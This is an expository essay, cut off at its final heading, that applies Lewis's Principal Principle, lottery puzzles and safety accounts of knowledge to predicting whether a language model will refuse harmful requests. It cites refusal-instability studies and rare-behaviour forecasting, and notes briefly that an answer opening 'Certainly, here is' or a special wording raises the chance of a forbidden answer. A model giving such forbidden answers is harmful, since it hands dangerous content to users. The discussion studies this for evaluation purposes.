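# Chance, credence and knowledge of future behaviour: from one query to many

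## The question and the terms it needs

A system that responds by chance can respond differently to the same input, and each possible response has its own probability. Slot machines work this way, and so do language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People regularly make flat predictions about such systems ("it won't do that"), often based only on a high probability. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have long debated how far a high probability supports a belief, a claim to knowledge or a plain statement about the future.

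Suppose a developer has trained a language model to refuse a certain kind of request, such as one for instructions for making a poison. The model gives a forbidden answer to each query of this kind with probability one in a thousand and otherwise refuses, and the result of one query does not affect the others. A *query* is one input to the system, a *sample* is one output that the system draws in response, and a *failure* is an output of the kind that someone claims will not occur, which here means a forbidden answer. Each query in the example gets one sample.

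Ruth and Felix both know the figure of one in a thousand. Ruth considers the next query in a queue of a thousand and says, "It will refuse the next one." Felix considers the whole queue and says, "It will refuse all of them." The probability of refusal is 99.9% for one query but only about 37% for all thousand, so Felix seems to have overreached. But he can reply that Ruth would presumably say the same of each query when its turn came, and that he has only combined her thousand statements. If she may make every one of them, it is hard to see which he should have left out.

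Ruth can be very confident that the model will refuse, but that doesn't settle whether she *knows* it will, or whether she may say so without adding "almost certainly".

### Chance, credence and knowledge

The word "probability" has two meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* traces the distinction to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who in 1945 separated an epistemic notion of probability, about evidence and belief, from an objective one. Philosophers now call objective probability "chance" and a person's degree of belief in a proposition her "credence".

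*Chance* is the objective probability of an event at a time. To use the philosopher David Lewis's examples, a coin about to be tossed has a certain chance of falling heads, and a radioactive atom has a certain chance of decaying within the year, whatever anyone believes about them. Lewis held that these chances exist even if there is no other such coin or atom, so a single event can have a chance. The chance depends on the process that leads up to the event. A coin that someone places heads up on a table shows the same face as one that was tossed and fell heads, but only the tossed coin got there by chance. Chance is also different from frequency. A fair coin can produce any sequence of heads and tails, although a long run of tosses is good evidence about its chance of heads. So a failure chance of "one in a thousand" describes how the model produces each answer, and a batch of a thousand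 queries may contain no failures or several.

*Credence* runs from 0 (certain that the proposition is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Once a tossed fair coin has landed, the chance of heads is either 0 or 1, but someone who has not seen the coin should still have a credence of one half. Similarly, once the model has responded to Ruth's query, the chance that it refused is either 0 or 1, but her credence that it refused can stay at 0.999 until she reads the response. Under Lewis's Principal Principle, roughly stated, a person who knows the chance of a future event should set her credence equal to that chance.

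*Knowledge* requires a true belief, not just a high credence. Someone who was sure that the shop was open, and finds it shut, did not know that it was open, however good her reasons were. Even a true belief held for good reasons can fail to be knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* retells Bertrand Russell's case of a person who looks at a clock at noon, sees that it reads noon, and believes it. Unknown to her, the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she had good reason to trust the clock, but she was right by luck, and most philosophers would say that she did not know the time.

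Timothy Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa hold that knowledge requires a *safe* belief, one that could not easily have been false, though they differ over the details. This sense of "safe" is unrelated to AI safety. The belief about the clock was unsafe because looking at it a few minutes earlier or later would have led to a false belief.

Suppose the model refuses Ruth's query. Her belief was true and her reasons were excellent, and at odds of 999 to 1 it sounds odd to call her lucky. Yet a ticket in a thousand-ticket lottery is as likely to lose as the model was to refuse, and most people deny that the ticket's owner knows it has lost before she hears the result. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it seems improper for her to assert flatly that she knows it, or to sell the ticket for a penny. But people readily claim to know that the elections will take place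 next month, though that too has some chance of turning out false. Much of the argument about Ruth is over whether her belief is more like the one about the ticket or the one about the elections.

### Where a per-query probability comes from

The figure in the example is assumed, but real language models have probabilities of this sort because of how they are built. A model handles text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A decoding procedure then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

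Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case with a vocabulary of four. A customer-support system must choose between looking up an order, escalating the case, asking for clarification and denying the request, and the model's scores for these are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Raising *e* to the power of each score gives 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368. Dividing each result by the total, 19.125, gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. To sample, the decoder lays these probabilities end to end on the line from 0 to 1 and draws a random number in that range. A draw of 0.5 falls in the stretch for looking up the order, and a draw of 0.99 falls in the stretch for denying the request. The system therefore denies the request in about one run in fifty, even though the model and the input are the same each time.

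Temperature, a setting that divides all the scores before the conversion, also changes the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of a denial in the toy case drops to about 0.001, and at 2 it rises to 0.079. Another setting, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, so under controlled conditions it gives the same query the same answer every time. A per-query probability therefore depends on the model, its settings and the exact input. As *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) stresses, the probability distribution that the model defines stays fixed, so two different answers to one prompt don't show that the model has changed in between.

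The probability of a complete answer is the probability of its first token, times that of its second given the first, and so on to the end. The sum of these products over all the answers that count as forbidden is the query's probability of failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the query's "elicitation probability", the probability that a sampled output shows the behaviour of interest. It is well defined, but nobody can compute it by listing every answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of just twenty tokens. In practice, developers usually have to estimate the probability by sampling outputs and counting the forbidden ones.

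"Chance", applied to a language model, means the probability of an answer given the model, its settings and the query, but not the state of its random-number generator. Computers normally use a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose whole output follows from its starting state. Anyone who fixes that state, the model, the input and the computing environment can reproduce the answer exactly. Philosophers who reserve the word "chance" for processes that are indeterministic at bottom, such as radioactive decay, would therefore not use it here, or perhaps for coin tosses. I think this matters little in Ruth's case, because she cannot see the generator's state and has no better guide to the next answer than the sampling probability. Someone who could see it might run the model in advance to learn the answer.

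### One query many times, many queries once

A tester can sample one query over and over, or sample many different queries once each. The two procedures measure different things.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put each of 876 harmful prompts to four small open models twenty times, using five random seeds (starting states for the generator) at each of four temperatures. Another language model then labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label. Some of that variation comes from mixing temperatures, but at a temperature of 1.0 alone, with only the seed varying, 13% to 24% of prompts still received more than one label. Even under greedy decoding, 5% to 12% did, which Larsen attributes to small numerical differences in the hardware's arithmetic and to errors by the judging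 model. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones, so a tester who sampled it once could have seen any of the three outcomes.

Developers' published figures mostly come from the other procedure. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* describes tests across many topics that assess one response to each query. It reports that Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025, responded harmlessly to 98.76% (±0.29 points) of requests that violated the company's rules. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on the documentation for a later model, gives that model's rate as 99.78%, or about two failures in a thousand. These rates are averages over a mixture of requests, so they depend on which requests are included. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a slightly lower rate than the previous model's,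 with the drop mainly in requests about illegal substances.

Two different models can both fail on average once in a thousand queries. The model in the running example has a 0.001 chance of failing on each query. The other, patchy model always refuses 999 queries out of every thousand and always answers the remaining one. Someone who draws queries at random and samples each of them once will see the same failure rate from both, and no amount of such data will tell them apart. Resending the same query can distinguish them. Over ten samples of a single randomly chosen query, the model in the example has about a 1% chance of failing at least once, while the figure for the patchy model stays at 0.1%.

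The difference also changes what Ruth's 0.999 means. For the model in the example, it is the chance that the model will refuse the next query. For the patchy model, the chance of refusal for the query in front of her is already 1 or 0, and 0.999 is only her credence that the query is one of the harmless ones. Real models seem to lie in between. Jones and colleagues found that many queries have small but non-zero elicitation probabilities, including some that the model usually refuses. In Larsen's data, though, instability is concentrated in certain topics. For one model, 89% of the copyright requests were clearly unstable, while none of the fifteen requests about self-harm were.

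### Claims about outcomes and claims about chances

Ruth and Felix both made *outcome claims*, flat statements about what will happen. Either could have made a *chance claim* instead, a statement about the probability of an outcome.

| | The next query | All thousand queries |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome claim | "It will refuse the next one." | "It will refuse all of them." |
| Chance claim | "The chance that it refuses the next one is 99.9%." | "The chance that it refuses all of them is about 37%." |

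One forbidden answer to the next query makes both outcome claims false. It doesn't refute either chance claim, since a process with a 99.9% chance of producing a refusal will sometimes produce something else. This makes it tempting for Ruth to fall back on the chance claim, but that claim gives no definite answer to a listener who wants to know what the model will do next. The chance claim can also be false. If the true failure probability is one in five hundred, Ruth is wrong about the chance, and no single output will show that she is wrong.

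Everyday wording also makes it easy to confuse a claim about each query with a claim about all of them. In the example, "It will almost certainly refuse each one" is true if it means that each query, taken singly, has a 99.9% chance of being refused. But "It will almost certainly refuse every one" suggests that a run of a thousand queries without a single failure is almost certain, which is false. A deployed model can receive a very large number of queries. Jones and colleagues contrast test sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployments that process billions a day.

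Judging what Ruth and Felix may believe, know and say takes four steps. The first goes from the chance of an outcome to a credence in it, the second from credence to knowledge, and the third from one query to many. The fourth goes from test results to the chance itself, which real developers cannot stipulate.

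## From known chance to degree of belief: the Principal Principle

Ruth is certain that the model has a 99.9% chance of refusing the next query, so she should normally be 99.9% confident that it will refuse. David Lewis stated this idea as a precise rule in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980). He called it the Principal Principle because he thought it captured everything we know about chance. The rule needs to be precise because someone who is certain of a chance should sometimes have a quite different credence, as in several cases involving language models.

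### The coin at noon

Lewis begins with a coin to be tossed at noon. An observer is sure that it has a 50% chance of falling heads and knows nothing else relevant, so her credence in heads should be 50%. Lewis then adds evidence that seems to favour heads. The coin's centre of mass is displaced, it fell heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, and thousands of tosses of duplicate coins gave about 90% heads. If the observer remains certain that the chance is 50% this time, her credence should still be 50%. This evidence bears on the noon toss only as evidence about the chance, and she is already certain of the chance.

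Lewis grants that it may be unreasonable to stay certain of the 50% figure in the face of such a record. He compares his rule to a moral code that forbids robbery but adds that anyone who robs anyway should rob only the rich. It can make sense to ask what someone should believe about the outcome given her certainty about the chance, even if she perhaps shouldn't be certain. Likewise, the principle takes Ruth from a chance of 99.9% to a credence of 0.999, but it doesn't show that 99.9% was the right figure.

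Now suppose that it is afternoon, and a reliable witness tells the observer that the coin fell heads in nine out of ten tosses, one of which was the noon toss. She is as sure as ever that the chance of heads just before noon was 50%, but Lewis puts the right credence in heads at "not far short of 100%". If she trusts the witness completely and has no idea which toss fell tails, her credence should be 90%, since the noon toss is as likely as any other to be the one that fell tails. This evidence resembles the 86 heads in 100, except that the ten tosses include the noon toss.

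### The formula

Lewis's principle is:

C(A | ch(A) = x and E) = x

*A* is a proposition about an outcome, such as that the coin falls heads. "ch(A) = x" is the proposition that the chance of A at a particular time is *x*, a number from 0 to 1. The vertical bar means "given", so C(A | B) is the credence in A supposing B is true, which equals C(A and B) divided by C(B). *E* is any further evidence that is compatible with the chance being x and is *admissible*, which means roughly that it bears on A only through A's chance. In words, given that the chance of A is x, and given any admissible evidence, the credence in A should be x.

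*C* is what Lewis calls a reasonable initial credence function, the degrees of belief a reasonable person would have before she had any evidence. Nobody is in that position, but the function gives a fixed starting point. The person's credences at any later time are her initial credences conditional on everything she has learned since.

Meacham (2010), in *Two Mistakes Regarding The Principal Principle*, shows why C can't be a person's present credences. Someone who has seen the coin fall heads has credence 1 in heads, and her credence is still 1 on the supposition that the chance before the toss was 50%. But if C were her present credences, the formula would put that conditional credence at 50%, which is a contradiction. If C is her initial credences instead, what she saw has to go into the formula as part of E. That evidence is inadmissible, so the formula doesn't apply and no contradiction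 arises.

The principle also doesn't require anyone's credence to match the true chance, whatever that happens to be. Lewis warns against replacing the number x with the phrase "the chance of A". A person would then have to be 50% confident of heads whenever the coin is fair, even if she thinks it is biased, which is absurd. Suppose the model's true failure chance is one in five hundred, but Ruth is certain that it is one in a thousand. She is wrong about the chance, but given that certainty she should still have a credence of 0.999 that the model will refuse.

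### What counts as admissible

What the principle requires depends on which evidence is admissible. If no evidence were admissible, the principle would be empty. If all evidence were, it would contradict itself, because anyone who had seen the coin fall heads would have to be both certain of heads and 50% confident of it. Lewis writes that he has "no definition of admissibility to offer", but he describes two kinds of information that are normally admissible.

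One kind of admissible information is history, which just before noon includes the results of all earlier tosses and every detail of the coin, the tosser and the surroundings, however hard to discover. Lewis says only that history is admissible "as a rule", because a seer or a time traveller could bring news of the future into the past. It is also hard to say which statements are purely about the past. "Fred was mortally wounded at 11:58" is in the past tense but implies that Fred dies later. Lewis doubted that any test of wording could sort such statements without circularity.

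The other kind is information about how chances depend on history, for instance that any coin with a certain structure is fair. Lewis combines the two kinds to restate his principle without the word "admissible". The chance of A at a time is the initial credence in A, conditional on the complete history up to that time and the complete theory of how chances depend on history. Lewis thought the two versions were equivalent except in some peculiar infinite cases. Meacham therefore finds it puzzling that Lewis did not define "admissible", since he could have called evidence admissible exactly when doing so makes the two versions agree.

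Chances change over time. Lewis imagines someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. Her chance of reaching the centre by noon is 42% at the start. It falls to 26% by 11:30 because she has strayed, rises to 78% by 11:45, then reaches 100% when she arrives at 11:49 and stays there. At 11:00, the information that her chance at 11:30 will be 26% is inadmissible because it reveals her bad luck in the first half hour. But the information that her chance would be 26% if she were to reach a certain fork at 11:30 is admissible.

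### When the chance is unknown

People are seldom certain of a chance. In Lewis's last question about the coin, the observer is 27% confident that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% confident that it is 35%, and 51% confident that it is 80%. Given each hypothesis, her credence in heads should equal the chance that the hypothesis assigns. Her overall credence is the average of those chances, weighted by her confidence in each:

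(0.27 × 0.50) + (0.22 × 0.35) + (0.51 × 0.80) = 0.62

Suppose Ruth is 90% confident that the chance of failure on her query is one in a thousand, and 10% confident that the query belongs to a type the model handles badly, with a failure chance of one in twenty. Her credence that the model will fail should then be (0.9 × 0.001) + (0.1 × 0.05) = 0.0059, or about 0.6%. This is nearly six times the chance she thinks most likely, because the second hypothesis contributes 0.005 of the total.

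A person who is certain that the failure chance is 0.59% has the same credence as Ruth that the model will fail, but the two should react differently to new evidence. Suppose that the model fails on one sample of the query. The person who is certain of the chance should still have a credence of 0.59% that the next sample will fail. But a failure is fifty times as probable if the model handles the query badly, so Ruth's confidence in that hypothesis should rise from 10% to about 85%, and her credence that the next sample will also fail should rise to just over 4%. Lewis, borrowing a term from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, calls credences that rest on certainty about chances "resilient", because admissible evidence doesn't shift them.

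The same rule applies to the patchy model, where Ruth's credence of 0.999 is an average over chances of 1 and 0. That average is the right credence for a single query, but she can't treat it as a known chance over many queries.

### What Ruth may take into account

Ruth knows that the model in the earlier example has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on each query. As long as she remains certain of that chance, her credence that it won't fail on the next query should stay at 0.999, even if she learns its weights (the numbers, set in training, from which it computes its scores), its temperature and the exact wording of the prompt before it starts its answer. Past outputs shouldn't change her credence either. If the model has just refused five thousand queries in a row, she shouldn't think that a failure is "due", and if it has just failed, she shouldn't think that the next query is safer.

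Once the model has answered, even vague information about the answer is inadmissible. Suppose a monitoring tool, like Lewis's witness, reports on what has already happened. It reports exactly one forbidden answer among the last ten, and Ruth's query was one of the ten. If she trusts the tool and doesn't know which answer it flagged, her credence that her query failed should be 10%, a hundred times the chance of failure before the draw.

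A half-written answer is more like the labyrinth, since the model picks its tokens one at a time and each pick can change the chance of a refusal. Suppose this chance is 99.9% at the start but would fall to 30% if the answer opened with "Certainly, here is". Ruth can know this conditional fact in advance without any effect on her credence in a refusal, but if she learns that the answer does open that way, her credence should fall to 30%.

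### Random seeds and deterministic chance

The random seed is harder to classify. Someone who has it can run the model in advance to learn the answer, so the seed looks inadmissible. But the software sets the seed before the model answers, and Lewis counts facts about the past as admissible.

Meacham, following the philosopher Ned Hall, gives an argument about crystal balls that shows the conflict. Suppose that an infallible crystal ball shows that a coin will fall heads, while the chance of heads is still 50%. If the ball is infallible, the history of the world up to now, which includes the image in the ball, guarantees heads. The chance of heads is then 100%, so the case is impossible. The seed raises the same difficulty, because if the history up to now settles the model's answer, it is hard to see how the chance of a refusal can still be 99.9%.

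Lewis held that there is no chance in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature settle everything that happens. He argued that his coin toss involved genuine chance because air resistance depends partly on chance events, the making and breaking of chemical bonds between the coin and the air. Readers who doubted that anyone could design a toss with a chance of exactly 50% could think of radioactive decay instead. On his view, a perfectly repeatable pseudo-random draw would have no chance strictly between 0 and 1.

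Meacham replies that this ban on deterministic chance appears to be independent of the Principal Principle and Lewis's other claims about chance. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Knowledge and Objective Chance*, point out that the notion of chance in statistical mechanics, the physics of very large numbers of particles, doesn't require indeterminism. A physicist can use a gas's temperature and pressure to calculate the probability that it will behave in a certain way, without knowing the position of each molecule. The chance of a refusal, which similarly leaves out the state of the generator, can be a chance in this sense. The seed is then inadmissible because it helps settle the answer and isn't among the facts that determine the chance.

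The dispute might be avoidable if real models aren't deterministic. In *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues collect reports of models whose outputs vary even when the tester fixes the seed, the temperature and the prompt. They attribute this to how the hardware does arithmetic. Computers round numbers during a calculation, so the sum of a long list can depend slightly on the order of addition. Processors running many operations in parallel don't always finish them in the same order. The network can then magnify the tiny differences until it produces a different token. Larsen's finding that some prompts received more than one label even under greedy decoding fits this account.

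This evidence shows that runs are hard to repeat, but not that the order in which a processor finishes its work is a matter of chance in Lewis's sense. The 99.9% comes from the model's scores and the generator's draw, not from rounding errors. The variation makes the seed a less reliable guide, because a rehearsal with the right seed could still differ from the live run. A rehearsed answer is then much like the report of Lewis's witness, which is inadmissible even though it could be wrong.

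Ruth's credence should be 0.999 whether or not pseudo-random draws have chances. If they do, this follows directly from the principle. If they don't, she can treat the refusal as already settled and average over the two possibilities: (0.999 × 1) + (0.001 × 0) = 0.999. But then the weights in the average need some other justification, presumably that she should regard all the possible states of the generator as equally likely. Lewis was wary of such principles of indifference. He wrote that nobody can obey too many different ones at once, and that it is hard to give good reasons for preferring some to others. In Ruth's case the assumption seems harmless, since the developer chose the generator so that its draws would be spread evenly.

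Knowing the seed wouldn't help Ruth much either. Discussions of the principle usually assume an ideal reasoner who sees every logical consequence of her evidence. Given the seed and full details of the model and the hardware, that reasoner could work out the answer. Ruth would have to run the model, and until she does, 0.999 is still the sensible degree of belief.

### The winner called Lucky

Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio describe a case in which the principle seems to give the wrong credence, even though nobody has any information from the future. Suzy knows that a fair lottery has a million tickets, each with a different owner, and that exactly one will win. Before the draw she introduces the name "Lucky" for whoever will in fact win, who turns out to be John. Because "Lucky" is a name for John and not a description of whoever wins, the chance that Lucky will win is the chance that John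 will win, which is one in a million. Suzy doesn't know who Lucky is, but she is certain that Lucky has the same one-in-a-million chance as everybody else. By the principle, her credence that Lucky will win should therefore be one in a million. Yet it should obviously be 1, since she introduced the name for the winner. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio conclude that the principle needs at least some revision.

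The philosopher Richard Bradley thinks the principle doesn't fail here. As Mahtani (2024) explains his view in *Replies to commentators*, "Lucky will win" can stand for two propositions. One is true however the draw goes, because in each case "Lucky" names whoever wins. The other is true only if John wins. The chance of the first and Suzy's credence in it are both 1, and for the second both are one in a million. The principle appears to fail only when someone compares the chance of one proposition with the credence in the other. Mahtani finds the idea promising but argues that it is difficult to say in general which kind of proposition people's credences are about.

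Her own proposal is that credence should follow the chances conditional on everything that one can know *a priori*, that is, without evidence from experience. Suzy can know a priori that Lucky will win, so the conditional chance is 1, which is the right result. But Mahtani argues that these conditional chances are 1 for every truth about the future. Let P be any such truth. On the standard account of the word "actually", if P is true, then "actually P" is true in every possible world, so its chance is 1. It is also a priori that P is true if and only if actually P is. So the chance of P, conditional on the a priori, is 1 as well. If the model is going to refuse, the conditional chance that it refuses is already 1, and Ruth has no way of finding that out. Bradley rejects the argument because he holds that if the chance of P is x, then the chance of "actually P" is also x. Mahtani takes this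 to mean giving up a widely held link between chance and possibility.

The same puzzle can arise with a language model. A developer about to sample ten answers to one prompt might use the name "Max" for whichever answer turns out longest. Ties aside, each answer has a one-in-ten chance of being the longest, but the developer is certain that Max will be. Ruth's case doesn't raise the puzzle, because the puzzle needs a name tied to the outcome itself, and she picks out her query by its place in the queue.

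### Chances that depend on the future

The other well-known problem arises on *reductionist* theories of chance, which hold that the whole pattern of events in the history of the world, including future events, determines the chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Basic Principles About Chance* illustrates the problem with a simple theory on which the chance of heads is the overall frequency of heads, rounded to a convenient value. Suppose a coin has landed heads in about half of a fairly small number of tosses, and its chance of heads is one half. Then there is a tiny but positive chance that the next million tosses will all land heads. If they did, the overall frequency would be close to 1, so the chance would not have been one half. Philosophers call such a future an *undermining* future. Given that the chance is one half, the principle requires a tiny positive credence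 in the million heads. But on this theory the million heads are incompatible with a chance of one half, so the credence should be zero.

Lewis wanted to believe that particular facts settle everything about the world, chances included, and he already saw in 1980 that chance was a threat to this view. In 1994 he, Hall and Michael Thau proposed a revised principle, which uses the chance of A conditional on the evidence:

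C(A | ch(A | E) = x and E) = x

If E includes the facts about the present chances, the chance of a million heads given E is zero, and the contradiction disappears. Not everyone accepts this diagnosis. Vranas argues in *Who's Afraid of Undermining?* that the original principle might not contradict Lewis's view. Finn (2014) argues in *Humean Supervenience Rebugged* that Lewis's repair failed.

For a single sampled answer, the two principles give practically the same credence. One refusal or failure barely affects the overall pattern of events, so conditioning on the present chances hardly changes the chance of that one event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original principle works for most particular, localised future events, and that people who don't think chances depend on the future can keep it anyway.

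### Credence without knowledge

A credence is enough for many decisions. Lewis points out that the higher someone thinks a lottery ticket's chance of winning is, the more confident she should be that it will win, and the more she should value it. If a forbidden answer would cost Ruth's company £10,000, insurance against a failure on the next query is worth about £10.

But the owner of a ticket in the thousand-ticket lottery should be just as confident that it will lose, and apparently doesn't know that it will. On the other hand, Timothy Williamson's *Reply to John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio* starts from the everyday judgment that we know many things about the future, although quantum mechanics gives each of them a small chance of being false. The Principal Principle doesn't settle which of these cases Ruth's resembles. Her credence that the model will refuse should be 0.999 in either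 case, unless she knows that it will refuse and that knowledge counts as evidence, which would make her evidence inadmissible.

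## How high the chance must be for knowledge of a future event

Suppose the model refuses the next query, as Ruth expected. Whether her belief was knowledge depends on how high the chance of refusal had to be, and on what else knowledge of the future requires.

### Beliefs with a low chance of being true

Someone who correctly guesses that a fair coin will land heads didn't know that it would. Philosophers have proposed several principles to explain why, which differ in how much they rule out as knowledge.

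Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio call their version Low Chance. If a person's belief has a low chance of being true at the time she holds it, and she is not "inadmissibly connected to the future", then her belief is not knowledge. The exception covers people like Lewis's seer and time traveller. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio avoid Lewis's phrase "inadmissible evidence" because they don't want to deny that people know things about the future, or that this knowledge is evidence.

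Low Chance is about the chance that the *belief* is true, rather than the chance of the event itself, because of Suzy's case. She knows that Lucky will win the lottery, although Lucky's chance is only one in a million, and her belief would have been true whichever ticket won. The distinction makes no difference for Ruth, since her belief is true only if the model refuses that particular query.

Dorr, Goodman and Hawthorne, in *Knowing Against the Odds*, discuss a related principle, Known Unlikelihood. According to this principle, if someone knows that there is a substantial objective chance that P, then for all she knows, P, meaning that she isn't in a position to know that P is false. So if Ruth knows that there is a substantial chance that the model will fail to refuse, she isn't in a position to know that it will refuse, even if it will.

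Known Unlikelihood seems to require a higher chance of truth than Low Chance does. A belief with a 60% chance of being true doesn't have a low chance, so Low Chance presumably doesn't rule it out as knowledge, but a 40% chance of error is surely substantial. But Known Unlikelihood applies only to people who know the chance. Suppose someone has found a wording that makes the model fail 95% of the time. Ruth, who has good evidence that the failure rate is one in a thousand, predicts a refusal and happens to be right. Known Unlikelihood doesn't apply to her, since she doesn't know that failure is likely, but Low Chance does, because her belief had only a 5% chance of being true.

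Dorr and colleagues are also attracted to a stronger principle that covers later chances: if there is *or will be* a substantial chance that P, then for all anyone now knows, P. A model's chance of refusing can change as it writes, as in the earlier example where it fell to 30% after the opening "Certainly, here is". If the answer will open that way and the model will still refuse, the stronger principle implies that Ruth doesn't know beforehand that it will refuse. If the chance that it won't refuse stays small throughout, the principle gives no reason to deny that she knows.

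None of these principles has a numerical threshold, but it would be strange to call one in a thousand a substantial chance, so Ruth's belief satisfies them. Felix's claim that the model will refuse all thousand queries has a 63% chance of being false, so it fails Known Unlikelihood. He could challenge that principle by arguing that people can always combine what they know.

### The demand for no chance of error

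A sceptic can set the limit at zero, so that nobody knows that something will happen if there is any chance that it won't. Ruth then doesn't know that the model will refuse, but she also knows almost nothing else about the future. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio give the example of a marble dropped indoors. On natural interpretations of quantum mechanics, there is a tiny chance that the marble will tunnel through the house to the ground underneath, leaving the floor intact. They call this a cosmic lottery with immensely many tickets. The prediction about next month's elections also has some chance of being wrong.

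The sceptic can defend this rule by appealing to safe belief. Philosophers often explain "could easily have happened" in terms of close possible worlds, which are ways things might have gone that differ little from how they actually went. A belief is safe if it is true in every close world where the person holds it. Suppose that whatever has any chance of happening does happen in some close world. Then the marble tunnels in some close world. The person who dropped it has already formed her belief that it will land on the floor, so her belief is false in that world. Her belief is therefore unsafe, and she doesn't know that the marble will land there.

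Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio think that defenders of safety should reject the assumption about close worlds. People don't ordinarily think that everything with a non-zero chance could easily happen, and they say, for instance, that there is no danger of dying from a simple medical procedure, because the chance is too small to count. It is much harder to reject the weaker assumption that an event with a *high* chance could easily happen. For example, a washing machine with a high chance of breaking down could easily break down. This assumption doesn't threaten knowledge about a single marble.

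The scepticism is also difficult to confine to the future. Dorr and colleagues consider a particular leaf on a maple that sheds all its leaves every winter. If nobody can know in autumn that the leaf will be off the tree by February, then presumably nobody can know in February that it is off the tree without having seen or heard about it since. If a sceptic hopes that determinism rules out the troublesome chances, then whether anyone knows what will happen when they drop a marble depends on physics.

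Some sceptics accept these results and say that people know only that the events are very likely. This view is consistent, but it gives Ruth no reason to worry about the model in particular, because on this view she doesn't know where a marble will land either.

### The ticket and the match

If the sceptic is wrong, a belief can be knowledge despite some chance of error. But two well-known cases suggest that a high chance of being true is not always enough to make a true belief knowledge.

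Hill and Schechter, in *Hawthorne's Lottery Puzzle and the Nature of Belief*, consider one of ten million tickets in a fair lottery. The ticket will lose, and its chance of losing is 99.99999%. Yet people are as reluctant to say that its owner knows it will lose as they are when there are only a thousand tickets, and adding more tickets doesn't seem to change this. The owner apparently needs something besides the odds to know that the ticket will lose.

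In *Knowledge and Lotteries*, Hawthorne connects this reluctance to how people speak and act. They seldom say flatly "This ticket won't win". If people should assert only what they know, that would be because the ticket's owner doesn't know it will lose. "I know it will lose, but there's a chance it will win" also sounds contradictory. And it would be absurd for her to reason that the ticket will lose, so keeping it will bring her nothing, so she should sell it for a penny.

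Hill and Schechter are tempted to say that the owner can know the ticket will lose. They deny that people should assert only what they know, since people don't usually criticise a speaker who had good reason for what she said, even if it turns out to be false. They also think practical reasoning has more to do with rational degrees of belief than with knowledge. If the prize is £5 million, a one-in-ten-million chance of winning is worth 50p, so selling the ticket for a penny is a bad deal whether or not the owner knows it will lose.

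The sentence may sound contradictory because "there's a chance it will win" is ambiguous. It can mean that the ticket has an objective chance of winning, or that it may win for all the speaker knows. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio point out that knowledge could be compatible with a chance of error in the first sense but not in the second.

People also seem to know some things from the odds alone. In *Giving Your Knowledge Half a Chance*, Bacon imagines that a hacker guesses once, at random, at his ten-digit password. The guess has a one-in-ten-billion chance of being right, and Bacon finds it clear that he can know it failed. He also finds it plausible that he knows he won't be living in a mansion next year, although he would buy one if he won the lottery. If he can draw the obvious conclusion from those two facts, he can know that he won't win. Bacon adds that many ticket buyers don't believe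 firmly enough that they will lose to know it, even if they are in a position to.

The other case, which Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio adapt from Skyrms, is harder to dismiss. A pyromaniac is about to strike a dry match of a brand that has always lit for her, and she infers that it will light. The match has a small chance of not lighting by friction, and it doesn't, but a burst of rare "Q-radiation" arrives at that moment and lights it. Her belief was true, well supported and highly likely to be true. Even so, she doesn't seem to have known that the match would light, because she was right by the same sort of luck as the person who read the right time off a stopped clock.

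Something similar could happen to Ruth. Suppose the random number drawn for her query would have produced a forbidden answer, but a stray particle flips a bit in the computer's memory and the model refuses. Her prediction of a refusal is then correct only by a fluke. In the ordinary case, the draw itself leads to a refusal, and it is less clear whether her belief is more like the one about the match, the one about the ticket or ordinary knowledge.

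### The threshold view

In *At the threshold of knowledge*, Rothschild and Spectre (2017) explore the view that someone can know a proposition only if its probability on her evidence is at least some number *k*. They focus on versions where *k* is less than 1, which leave room for knowledge of uncertain events. Meeting the threshold is not sufficient for knowledge. Many philosophers are implicitly committed to such a view, because they hold that knowledge requires rational belief and that rational belief requires a credence above some value short of certainty.

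The view can't by itself explain why the ticket's owner doesn't know that it will lose. Whatever *k* is, the chance that a given ticket will lose reaches it in a large enough lottery. If *k* is 0.999999, a million tickets are enough. Raising *k* further would only exclude beliefs that people normally count as knowledge. For example, a driver's belief that her car is still where she parked it is probably less likely to be true than the belief that a given ticket in a lottery of ten million will lose. Someone who thinks that the ticket's owner doesn't know needs a further condition. Hill and Schechter would instead accept that the ticket's owner can know.

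Any view needs a condition beyond high probability to explain why the pyromaniac doesn't know that the match will light. Her evidence made it very probable that it would, so her belief could meet a high threshold, and the later fluke doesn't change how strong that evidence was.

Ruth's belief meets the threshold if *k* is 0.99 but not if it is 0.9999. Rothschild and Spectre allow that the threshold may vary with context, so it might be higher for a dangerous request than for a trivial one. But the view doesn't specify the number, and even if Ruth's belief meets the threshold, it may fail to be knowledge for other reasons.

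### Safe belief

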